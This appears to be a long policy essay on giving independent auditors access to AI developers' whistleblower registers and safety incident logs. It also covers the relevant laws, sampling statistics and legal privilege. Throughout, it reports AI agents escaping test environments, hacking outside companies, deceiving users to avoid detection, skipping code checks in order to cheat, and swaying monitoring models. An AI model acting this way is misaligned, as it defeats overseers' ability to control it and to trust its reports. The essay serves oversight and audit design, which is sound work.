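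Research disagreements are harder to classify. Suppose a scientist thinks an evaluation understates what a model can do, and her team leader disagrees. If every such argument counted as a complaint, the register would fill with ordinary scientific disagreements, and researchers might stop arguing in writing. A workable rule is to treat the disagreement as a complaint once she asks someone to change or review a decision on safety grounds, or alleges that a colleague suppressed or misreported a result. In either case, the auditor can check whether the people who made the release decision knew about her objection, without having to settle the scientific question.

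If a developer's chief lawyer signs the auditor's contract and supplies the files, the auditor can't expect that office to hand over a complaint about the chief lawyer. The auditor needs a contact on the board and the right to go directly to the hotline provider. Published information is inconsistent on whether developers have a separate route for complaints about senior executives. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives OpenAI and Google full marks for having one and Anthropic and Meta none, while AIWI found no separate process for senior leadership in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had told FLI in 2025 that staff can report to a board member or committee, which may explain the difference. Meta told FLI that under a protocol it was drafting, all reports would eventually go to a group that includes its Chief AI Officer, so a complaint about that officer would need another route.

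The last hard case is a register with no entries. The auditor should first send a test report to check that the hotline works, then look for complaints in exit interviews, personnel files and lawsuits, and ask staff whether they know how to report something. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of the current and former frontier-company staff AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their company's system, and that one person found it uncomfortable even to ask. The interviews are not a representative survey, and AIWI campaigns for stronger systems. Staff who do understand the system may still avoid using it because of advice they have received. AIWI recommends seeing a lawyer before raising a serious concern, and reports that the National Whistleblower Center advises people generally to avoid internal channels, especially if the legal department handles the reports. An auditor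 who finds no complaints elsewhere can conclude that the developer recorded none, but not that staff had none.

### Channels required by law

In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind called for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation (Computer Weekly, *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, 2024). OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members.

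California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, made part of this request compulsory. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces the whistleblower section, which requires a large frontier developer to have a reasonable internal process for certain employees to report concerns anonymously. They can report good-faith concerns that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer broke the law's rules for frontier AI. The developer must give the employee who reported monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

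The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the same duties as California's law in almost the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois duties apply from 1 January 2027 and that New York's law on frontier AI has no whistleblower provisions. It also presents the Illinois duties as going beyond California's, and says that officers and directors in Illinois receive quarterly summaries. However, both statutes refer to the "disclosures and responses" themselves, so on a plain reading the half-page in the earlier invented example would not be enough.

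An auditor could use the records that these duties create. Each open case should have a dated update every month, and each quarter should have a set of papers that went to the directors. The auditor could easily spot a case that has no updates, or one that appears in the register but not in the directors' papers.

But the laws cover only some complaints. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The engineer's complaint about his manager would probably not be covered unless he believed the company had also broken the law. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, have a right to the anonymous process. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the scope of this term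 ambiguous. A register that a developer built only to comply with these laws could therefore omit many of the complaints an auditor needs to see.

Neither law specifies how long a developer must keep the disclosures, and neither complaint section gives an outside auditor access to them. The yearly audit Illinois will require covers a different section of its Act. The Illinois list of violations subject to civil penalties also omits the complaint channel.

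### What developers have published

OpenAI's January 2026 policy is 13 pages long, and AIWI called it the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. AIWI had sent OpenAI comments on the previous three-page version, and in a preliminary review it judged that the new policy significantly or partly addressed 8 of 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the comments arrived. In November 2025, OpenAI had told FLI in a survey that it had no specific timelines for acknowledging or resolving reports, so the two-day and 30-day targets were new.

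AIWI also found that the policy did not commit OpenAI to several things that SB 53 requires, including monthly updates and quarterly reports to officers and directors. OpenAI may do these things without writing them into the policy, and an auditor with the register could check. Under the policy, contract workers should go to their own employer first if a concern does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency. Staffing firms may therefore hold some complaints about work at OpenAI, which an auditor would have to request separately.

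Anthropic has published a narrower policy. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI pointed out that other misconduct is dealt with in separate policies that were not public. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for employees' safety concerns: an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A complaint might appear in any of these, so an auditor who wanted a complete list would have to combine the complaints from all three and remove duplicates, as in the example with three lists.

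The other leading developers publish less. Google has a public code of conduct but keeps its whistleblowing policies internal. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders cannot retrieve.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) scores these systems on 29 items, such as whether someone can report anonymously and whether investigators are independent of the people they investigate. Most items come from the international standard ISO 37002, International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and FLI adds some specific to AI. Each item gets 0 to 10 points, with 0 if FLI has no information. The items form five groups, and the overall scores match a simple average of the group scores. The 2025 column below comes from FLI's July 2025 edition. The "oversight" column is the group for system governance and quality assurance, which covers outcome statistics,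 record retention, secure documentation, staff training and independent certification.

| Developer | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Oversight, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 5.6 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 4.7 | 2 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not scored | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mistral | not scored | 0.5 | 0 |
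| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Small differences between the top four scores mean little. The scores measure what companies write about their systems, including in unverified survey answers. Google scored almost as high as Anthropic in 2026 without publishing a policy, because FLI relied on what Google had told it. Some individual scores also look wrong. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way reporting in 2026, down from 10 a year earlier, although its policy describes a hotline that lets it communicate with people who stay anonymous.

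The oversight column is the most relevant to an auditor and has the lowest scores. Meta's 2 comes entirely from its training programme. No company got a point for outcome statistics, retention rules, a documented audit trail or independent certification. These zeros may partly reflect missing information, since Anthropic had scored 7 for statistics and 8 for certification in 2025. Even so, an auditor at any of these companies can't assume that old complaint files still exist.

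### Outcome data, and who can see the register

AIWI has called on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies (Level 1) and evidence of how well their systems work (Level 2). Level 1 includes who can report, who investigates and how long it takes. For Level 2, AIWI's examples include the numbers of reports received and resolved, the share that were anonymous, summaries of outcomes and corrective action, and complaints of retaliation. They also include how satisfied people who reported were with the process, how often they appealed, and what share of them later left the company. AIWI also wants evidence that staff know about and trust the system, and regular reviews, ideally by an independent external auditor. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. When AIWI issued its call, no major AI company published such data,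 and FLI's 2026 scores give no sign that any has started.

These figures would be useful to people who will never see a complaint file, but a company could give the public an unverified count, such as "14 complaints", just as it could give one to its board. An auditor with access to the register and the hotline log could check the count, and the public could then rely on it without learning who complained.

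No published policy appears to give an outside auditor a right to see the register. FLI gave all nine companies 0 for regular third-party audits of their whistleblowing systems. OpenAI's policy limits information about a report to a small number of people with a strict need to know, and does not mention external auditors. The company could decide that an auditor needs to know, but it could later change its mind. Under the policy's rules for the EU, OpenAI also needs a person's explicit consent to reveal their identity beyond authorised personnel, unless the law requires disclosure. An auditor there might therefore have to work from files without names.

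## Access to safety incident records

Incident records usually contain less information about individual employees than complaints do, but there are far more of them, because monitoring software generates many automatically. An auditor therefore depends heavily on how the developer's staff select, grade and close these records.

### What counts as an incident

Some definitions of an incident require harm. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a hazard. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses both definitions in a framework for analysing why AI agents fail. It notes that aviation, healthcare and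 industrial operations collect data on near misses as well as accidents.

Auditors also need records of near misses, which a list of harmful events would leave out. Suppose an agent tries to send customer data to an outside server, and a network filter that an engineer installed the day before blocks it. Nobody is harmed, but the agent should never have tried this, and only lucky timing stopped it.

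A definition that includes near-failures needs a test for them, or staff will interpret the term as they like. One option is to count an event if a single further failure would have led to harm or a breach of the developer's safety policy. The sweep of network ports that OpenAI's monitoring detected on 27 June would probably count. An alert that an engineer set off with a routine network scan would not, but the auditor still has to see it, because someone at the developer decided it was routine. The right of access should therefore cover events that staff looked at and dismissed.

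The number of incidents also depends on how "incident" is defined. California's attorney general alleges 80 incidents at OpenAI, but someone using another definition could honestly count many more or many fewer.

### Incidents that developers must report by law

A developer might offer an auditor the incidents it has reported to the authorities, since the law already defines these. But the legal category is much narrower. California's SB 53 makes frontier developers report "critical safety incidents", which the statute limits to four situations:

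- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

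Unless a model has deceived its developer in this way, an event counts only if it has caused actual harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Illinois Act closely tracks the definitions in California's law and in New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The three states differ more in their deadlines, as reported by Counsel Stack for California, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* for New York, and Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* for Illinois. The table also includes the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily.

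| Law or code | What developers report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| Illinois Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm |

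EU law defines a serious incident as one that has led to harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, so most near misses fall outside the Code as well. However, the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) states that the break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's law, because the law focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. This reading is open to some argument, since the law's exception is for tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. Developers make such judgements privately, so an auditor should see the reasons for each decision not to report an event, as well as the reports themselves.

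An earlier version of New York's law was closer to what an auditor needs. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a duty to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request or someone gaining unauthorised access to its weights. The bill reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced that text.

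Even for the few reportable incidents, the auditor needs internal records to check whether the developer reported on time. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, which can be hard to date. At OpenAI, staff saw signs of trouble in late May and again on 27 June, before the company opened a security incident on 5 July. Later, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour in the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's realisation that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A developer could defend any of these points as the date of discovery, depending on what it says it discovered.

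The reports can be very short. Under New York's law, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. An auditor could not tell from this information whether staff had ignored an earlier warning.

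### What access should cover

The auditor should start with the rules for grading severity, including old versions. Suppose a developer requires a written review of every escape from a test environment, then changes the rule in April so that escapes without outside contact no longer need one. Reviews fall from 18 in the first quarter to 7 in the second. The auditor regrades the second quarter's events under the old rule and finds that 19 would have needed a review. The change may have been sensible, but a board that saw only the two totals would wrongly think safety had improved.

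Auditors should receive the edit history of closed and reclassified tickets so they can identify any downgraded shortly before a board meeting or reporting deadline. They should also check merged tickets, because merging ten similar events into one ticket saves time but makes a recurring problem look like a single failure.

The auditor also needs the raw transcripts behind the summaries. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. The logs can include the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. They cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought showed that it planned to cheat by skipping some of the checks on its code. An investigator who read only the result might have recorded a successful test.

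Transcripts can run to thousands of pages, so developers and auditors may use AI models to summarise them. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the models his team used to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts were "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning (The Indian Express, *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). An auditor should therefore read some transcripts in full and compare them with the summaries. Logs can also be unreliable, so the auditor should compare them with other evidence.

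Root-cause reviews show whether the developer understood what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups: how developers built the system, the circumstances it was working in, and errors in how it understood or carried out its task. For example, an agent might send private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions and the developer had not screened the agent's inputs. If the reviewers blame only the web page, the developer may block that site but leave the agent exposed to hidden instructions on other sites.

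A review that quickly attributes an incident to one cause may also be wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination. An auditor who reads a year of reviews can also see whether any of them cover management's role. In aviation, a widely used classification of causes includes poor supervision and organisational processes as well as crew errors. If all 20 of a developer's reviews attribute the incident to the model or a junior engineer, the developer has probably not examined its managers' role closely.

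Finally, the auditor should get a list of promised fixes with their original due dates. For example, a developer might report that none of its 40 open fixes is overdue, but the auditor could find from the original dates that managers had postponed nine of them, including a network restriction that would have prevented a later incident. The auditor should also test a few of the fixes marked as complete, since an engineer can close a ticket without solving the problem.

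### What a random sample can find

A large developer's log may contain thousands of entries, and the auditor will have time to check only some of them. If staff assigned the wrong severity grade to a share *p* of the entries, each randomly chosen entry has a probability of 1 − *p* of being graded correctly. The probability that a random sample of *n* entries includes at least one wrong grade is therefore about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

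| Share of entries with the wrong grade | Chance that 60 entries include at least one | Entries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that the log is much longer than the sample, so for a short log it slightly understates the auditor's chance of sampling a wrongly graded entry. If a log has 400 entries and eight have the wrong grade, a sample of 149 has about a 98% chance of including at least one of them.

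It also assumes that the auditor will recognise a wrong grade on reading the entry, which depends on what the auditor can see. If half of the errors are obvious only from the full transcript, an auditor who reads just the tickets can detect errors in 1% of the entries instead of 2%, and needs 299 entries instead of 149. Withholding transcripts to save the auditor time might therefore double the number of entries the auditor has to read.

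If the auditor checks 149 random entries and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that staff misgraded less than about 2% of the log. In a log of 5,000 entries, nearly 100 could still be misgraded, including the most serious event of the year. The auditor should also choose some entries deliberately, such as every downgraded ticket and every event that involved the same model or server as a known serious incident.

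Random samples are likely to miss rare events. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found that its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. If each incident took up one session, a random sample of 1,000 sessions would have about a 2% chance of including any of them.

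### Events missing from the log

Auditors cannot find an unlogged event by reviewing the log, whether they read a sample or all of it. Anthropic's review of 141,006 sessions had missed a set of test sessions. The company identified them in August and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. An auditor who carefully reread all 141,006 sessions would not have found this incident, because the list of sessions was incomplete.

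The auditor can estimate how many events are missing by using a second list from another source. In a hypothetical example, a developer's incident log contains 120 events for the year. The auditor compiles a list of 80 events from interviews and chat messages, 48 of which are also in the log.

| | On the auditor's list | Not on the auditor's list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 48 | 72 | 120 |
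| Not in the log | 32 | 48 (estimate) | 80 (estimate) |
| Total | 80 | 120 (estimate) | 200 (estimate) |

The log contains 120 events, including 48 of the 80 on the auditor's list, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all events, there were 120 / 0.6 = 200 events in total. Together the lists contain 152 different events, which leaves an estimated 48 on neither.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that an event on one list is no more or less likely than any other event to be on the other. In practice, both lists will tend to include the same conspicuous events. Suppose there were 400 events, 100 of them conspicuous. The log has 90 of the conspicuous events, the auditor's list has 50, and 45 are on both. Each list also has 30 of the inconspicuous events, and three of those are on both. The totals are still 120, 80 and 48, so the auditor would again estimate 200 events, with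 48 on neither list, when 248 are actually on neither.

The error is even worse if one list comes from the other. If software had generated the second list from the log, all 80 of its events would be in the log, and the formula would give a total of 120. The auditor would conclude that the log was complete, no matter how many events it was missing.

The estimate can also be too high. Staff may not mention events in an interview if they know the log already covers them, which reduces the overlap. The two lists may also describe the same event differently. If the auditor recognises only 24 of the 48 shared events, the estimate doubles to 400.

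The auditor should therefore treat the estimate of 200 as a reason to keep looking, and be careful about publishing it. The 32 events on the auditor's list but not in the log are much stronger evidence. If they are real incidents and the auditor has matched the lists correctly, they prove, without any assumption about independence, that the log is incomplete.

For models already in public use, an auditor could take the second list from outside the company. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the UK government, has recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 in which AI systems seemed to evade control or pursue goals their users did not intend, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The observatory finds them in posts on X, mostly by software developers. An auditor could check whether a company's log includes the cases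 that involve its models. The observatory says it probably undercounts incidents, since a user has to notice one, realise that it matters and post about it. It would also miss nearly all incidents in internal testing.

### Whether model access can replace records

A developer might prefer to give an auditor more access to its models rather than access to its incident log. Goyal and colleagues studied this general kind of trade by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of a model's internal workings it could access.

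What helped most depended on the task. More queries and a larger auditor network helped more than seeing the model's internals when the task was to estimate how differently the model treated two groups of people. But when the task was to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different one, an auditor that saw only the final answers did no better than chance, however many queries it made.

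The researchers also tested how well an auditor could detect lies told by four language models, using a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's internals scored 0.90 on average, while one with 100 transcripts and access to a single internal layer scored 0.92. But even with the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from the training data. An auditor who searches transcripts this way could therefore miss new kinds of deception.

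The paper names logs and documentation as kinds of access that future work could test, so it provides no direct evidence on how useful an incident log is to an auditor, or on whether model access could make up for a missing one. Still, the result for substituted answers shows that more evidence of the same kind may not help if the company chooses what the auditor sees, which suggests that a longer sample from an incomplete log may not help either.

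### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR compiled its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mostly without internal logs. The catalogue contains 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. It accompanies METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, which assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The assessment was a pilot that any of the four companies could have left without public notice.

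Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests of models that the companies had shared. METR had judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating, and included those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents that METR searched with an AI agent. Of those, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards (reports that accompany new models) and three were in an OpenAI blog post. Companies in the pilot shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour.

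METR graded each case on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a test environment. Deception measures what it did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight someone would have needed to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, then placed each case within its tier. In 25 cases the agent showed both overreach and deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

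The catalogue shows that such behaviour occurs, but not how often. METR chose cases that were interesting or had detailed enough published descriptions, and does not compare their number with the total number of sessions. Readers also cannot conclude from the catalogue that Anthropic's models behave worse than others. Most of the public cases come from Anthropic because it had published detailed accounts of them, and a company that published no accounts would have no public cases in the catalogue.

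The catalogue also does not show how serious the worst incidents are, because METR says it cannot rule out much more severe ones that companies did not catch or report. METR also says that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents, but this partly reflects how it collected them, since an incident that monitoring missed would have been less likely to appear in a test report or system card.

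An auditor with a right to see the logs could do much better, since it could count the entries, draw a random sample and grade the events itself. The catalogue would still be useful as a separate list to check the log against. If one of the 21 cases from Anthropic's system cards were missing from the company's incident log, the auditor would know that the log was incomplete or that staff had not treated the case as an incident.

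### Investigating a single incident

A log can show that an agent broke out of its test environment and how staff responded, but it often doesn't show why the agent broke out. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed a procedure for investigating the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

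Some of METR's questions concern what happened, including which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning changed, whether several copies of a model worked together, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. The rest concern causes, such as whether a particular training run had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would work.

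To answer them, investigators would need several kinds of access:

- They would run all of the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. In the Hugging Face investigation, they could not query the main model, according to Goyal and colleagues.
- They would have complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked (the machines, files and tools available to them), so that they could reconstruct events.
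- They would interview staff, who may know why nobody stopped a test.
- They would use AI models to search the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents had happened during training.

METR adds that an even more thorough investigation could include retraining without certain parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. It says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner.

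Most audits would not need all of this. To check that a developer reviewed every serious failure within seven days, an auditor needs the log, some transcripts and interviews, but does not need to run the model. If the developer claims that it has fixed the cause of an incident, the auditor should rerun the model in the original environment to see whether it misbehaves again. This is possible only if the developer has kept both the model and the environment, so the duty to preserve records should cover both.

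METR's procedure also depends on someone choosing which incidents are the most serious. If the developer chooses, an incident that its staff rated too low will never be investigated, no matter how much access investigators would have had. An auditor with the full log can check these choices and propose others. Investigators can also look beyond the incidents they were hired to examine. When Anthropic engaged METR to study its four incidents, it agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period when they occurred, so METR could search for events the company's own review had missed.

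## Confidentiality, legal privilege and employees who talk to auditors

A developer may withhold a complaint file from an auditor to protect the person who complained. Developers can also argue that staff will report less if outsiders read what they write, that showing lawyers' files to an auditor could let the company's opponents in court obtain them, and that auditors may leak secrets. These arguments have some merit, but they rarely justify withholding an entire record.

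### Protecting complainants' identities

Article 16 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019) forbids disclosing a whistleblower's identity to anyone beyond the staff authorised to receive or follow up on reports, unless the whistleblower explicitly consents. The same applies to any other information from which someone could deduce the identity, directly or indirectly. The article makes an exception for disclosures that EU or national law requires in an official investigation or court case, if they are necessary and proportionate. An auditor hired by the developer is not one of the authorised staff, and its audit is not an official investigation. The developer could authorise the auditor to follow up on reports, since the directive lets companies use outside providers for their channels, but the auditor would then be running part of the system it is supposed to check.

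The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts and the external auditor) to set up a way for employees to submit concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. When a report is anonymous, the company has no name to leak, although the content can still reveal who wrote it. The requirement doesn't cover concerns about AI safety.

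Suppose a file without names describes how someone on a five-person testing team objected when the manager kept a test running on the night of 14 March. The manager is one of the five, which leaves four people who could have complained. The rota shows that only two of them worked that night, and one of those two wrote the ticket recommending that the test continue. Anyone with the rota and the ticket can work out who complained. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that a five-digit ZIP code, date of birth and sex were together enough to single out 87% of Americans, and colleagues know far more about each other than that.

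Removing names will often fail to hide the complainant from a thorough auditor, who needs the rota and the ticket to check whether the complaint is true. It still helps if a file is lost or leaked. A more important safeguard against retaliation is that the auditor must not tell the manager who complained. The auditor also has to be careful in its own report, because a breakdown of complaints by team could identify a complainant on a small team.

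Three methods are available, and they work best together. The first is to pseudonymise the files, which is enough for most of the register. The developer or its hotline provider replaces each name with a code and keeps the key. If the code stays the same across files, the auditor can see that P7 complained twice, and can match P7 to performance ratings that personnel staff have coded the same way.

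With the complainant's consent, the auditor can read the full file and interview the person, and the disclosure complies with Article 16. But people who consent may differ from people who refuse. Suppose 40 people complained and eight of them say the company punished them for it. If 30 consent, including only two of those eight, the auditor will find alleged retaliation in 7% of the cases it sees, compared with 20% of all cases. The auditor should therefore learn how many refused. Someone other than the developer should ask for consent, because an employee may not feel free to answer honestly if the legal department asks.

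The last method is to have a go-between, such as an outside lawyer or ombudsman, read the full file and answer the auditor's written questions, for example whether the investigator ever spoke to the responder. Only one more person learns the complainant's identity, instead of a whole audit team, but the auditor has to trust the go-between's reading of the evidence and should at least have a say in choosing them. Go-betweens are best kept for the few files in which the events described identify the complainant and the complainant has not consented to disclosure.

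### Whether outside readers would deter reports

Some safety systems shield reports from outsiders so that people keep making them. In the aviation safety action programmes of US airlines, pilots, mechanics and other staff report safety problems, including their own mistakes. Every report goes to a committee, which usually has one representative each from the airline, the union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If the committee accepts a report, the FAA does not impose fines or licence suspensions. The committee does not accept reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification. Federal rules also limit the FAA's release of the reports to the public.

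The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives American hospitals comparable protection. A hospital can send its analyses of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, which studies them and advises on improvements. The law calls this material "patient safety work product" and makes it confidential, and people who sue the hospital generally cannot obtain it.

The evidence that such shields increase reporting is suggestive at best. The FAA started a confidential reporting scheme in 1975 but soon concluded that it would work better if the reports went to a body with no power to punish. NASA took over in 1976 and has since received more than two million reports. In 2008 the pilots' programme at American Airlines lapsed because the company and the union could not agree on protection from discipline. In healthcare, the US health department's inspector general reported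 in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation and that nearly all of those found it valuable. None of this shows how many reports people would have made without the shield, but the aviation cases do suggest that staff care a great deal about whether those who read their reports can punish them.

The confidential reporting systems in aviation and health care were not designed to keep out an auditor bound to secrecy. The FAA, which regulates the airlines, sits on the committee that reviews reports. The patient safety law lets a hospital show protected material to its accreditor, lawyers and accountants, as long as they do not pass it on. The accreditor may not penalise the hospital for taking part in the reporting system in good faith. The law does not protect a patient's medical record, even if it protects an analysis of the same error. By analogy, a developer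 might restrict how an auditor uses a frank staff account of a mistake, but not how the auditor uses alerts and tickets that already existed.

The comparison weakens if the auditor publishes its findings or reports to a regulator that can fine the developer. Staff would then need to know that the auditor will not attach individual accounts to its findings. A developer could also test whether auditor access deters staff from raising concerns. If complaints fell from 40 to 25 in the year after auditors gained access, for example, the developer could use an anonymous survey to ask staff whether they had kept a concern to themselves and why.

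### Investigations run by lawyers

Legal privilege gives a developer a stronger reason to withhold a law firm's file on an incident. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that even METR's staff, who have employee-level access at Anthropic, may not see legally privileged information. How much this hides from an auditor depends on how the developer investigates incidents.

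US law protects such files in two ways. The first, attorney-client privilege, covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to what employees told company lawyers whom management had asked to investigate suspected bribes. In 2014 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held, in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root*, that the privilege applies if legal advice was one of the significant purposes of an internal investigation, so it can cover investigations that regulations required. If a developer has lawyers direct an investigation from the start, conduct the interviews and hire the technical experts, it can claim privilege over much of what they write.

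Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation, whether or not a lawyer writes them. It is less absolute than attorney-client privilege, because an opponent can obtain the factual parts by showing that it has a substantial need for them and no reasonable way to get equivalent information elsewhere. Courts rarely order anyone to reveal a lawyer's own thinking, however.

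Hiring experts through a law firm does not guarantee that their reports will be protected from disclosure. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's lawyers engaged the security firm Mandiant, which already had a contract with the bank for similar work. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers suing it, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. An AI developer that routinely reviews its incidents could similarly struggle to claim that a review was prepared for litigation.

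The effect of showing a protected file to an auditor depends on the type of protection. A company generally loses attorney-client privilege over a document by showing it to an outsider, including an auditor, and most courts do not let the company withhold it from anyone else afterward. This matters to a company such as OpenAI, which California is suing. Work-product protection usually survives unless the company shows the document to an adversary or to someone likely to pass it to one.

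*United States v. Deloitte* (D.C. Circuit, 2010) applied this rule to an auditor. In a tax dispute with Dow Chemical, the government wanted three documents held by Deloitte, Dow's auditor. The first was a memo by a Dow accountant and an in-house lawyer, and the second was a tax opinion by outside lawyers. Dow had shown both to Deloitte, which had to judge whether the company had set aside enough money for the dispute. Deloitte had written the third, a record of a meeting at which Dow's lawyers discussed possible litigation.

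The court held that Dow had not waived work-product protection by sharing its two documents with Deloitte. Deloitte was not a potential opponent in the tax case, even though it could have refused to approve Dow's accounts. Dow could also reasonably expect secrecy, because accountants' professional rules forbade Deloitte to disclose confidential client information. The third document was an auditor's memo. The court held that such a memo can contain the client's work product, and sent the case back for the lower court to examine how much of this memo was Dow's work product. The ruling did not protect attorney-client communications shown to an auditor.

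Other courts have ruled that sharing documents with an auditor waived protection. In *United States v. MIT* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the university had lost both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection by giving documents to the US defence department's audit agency, which was checking its bills and could have ended up in a dispute with it. In *Medinol v. Boston Scientific* (2002), a New York court found that a company had waived work-product protection by showing documents to its private auditor, because the auditor, as a public watchdog, had different interests from the company's.

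AI safety auditors are in a weaker position than Deloitte was. They have no long-established professional code of secrecy for a court to rely on, so a contract would have to impose the duty of confidentiality. A court might also treat an auditor that must report to a regulator as a route by which documents could reach an adversary. A developer could reasonably refuse to show such an auditor its lawyers' assessment of whether the developer is liable.

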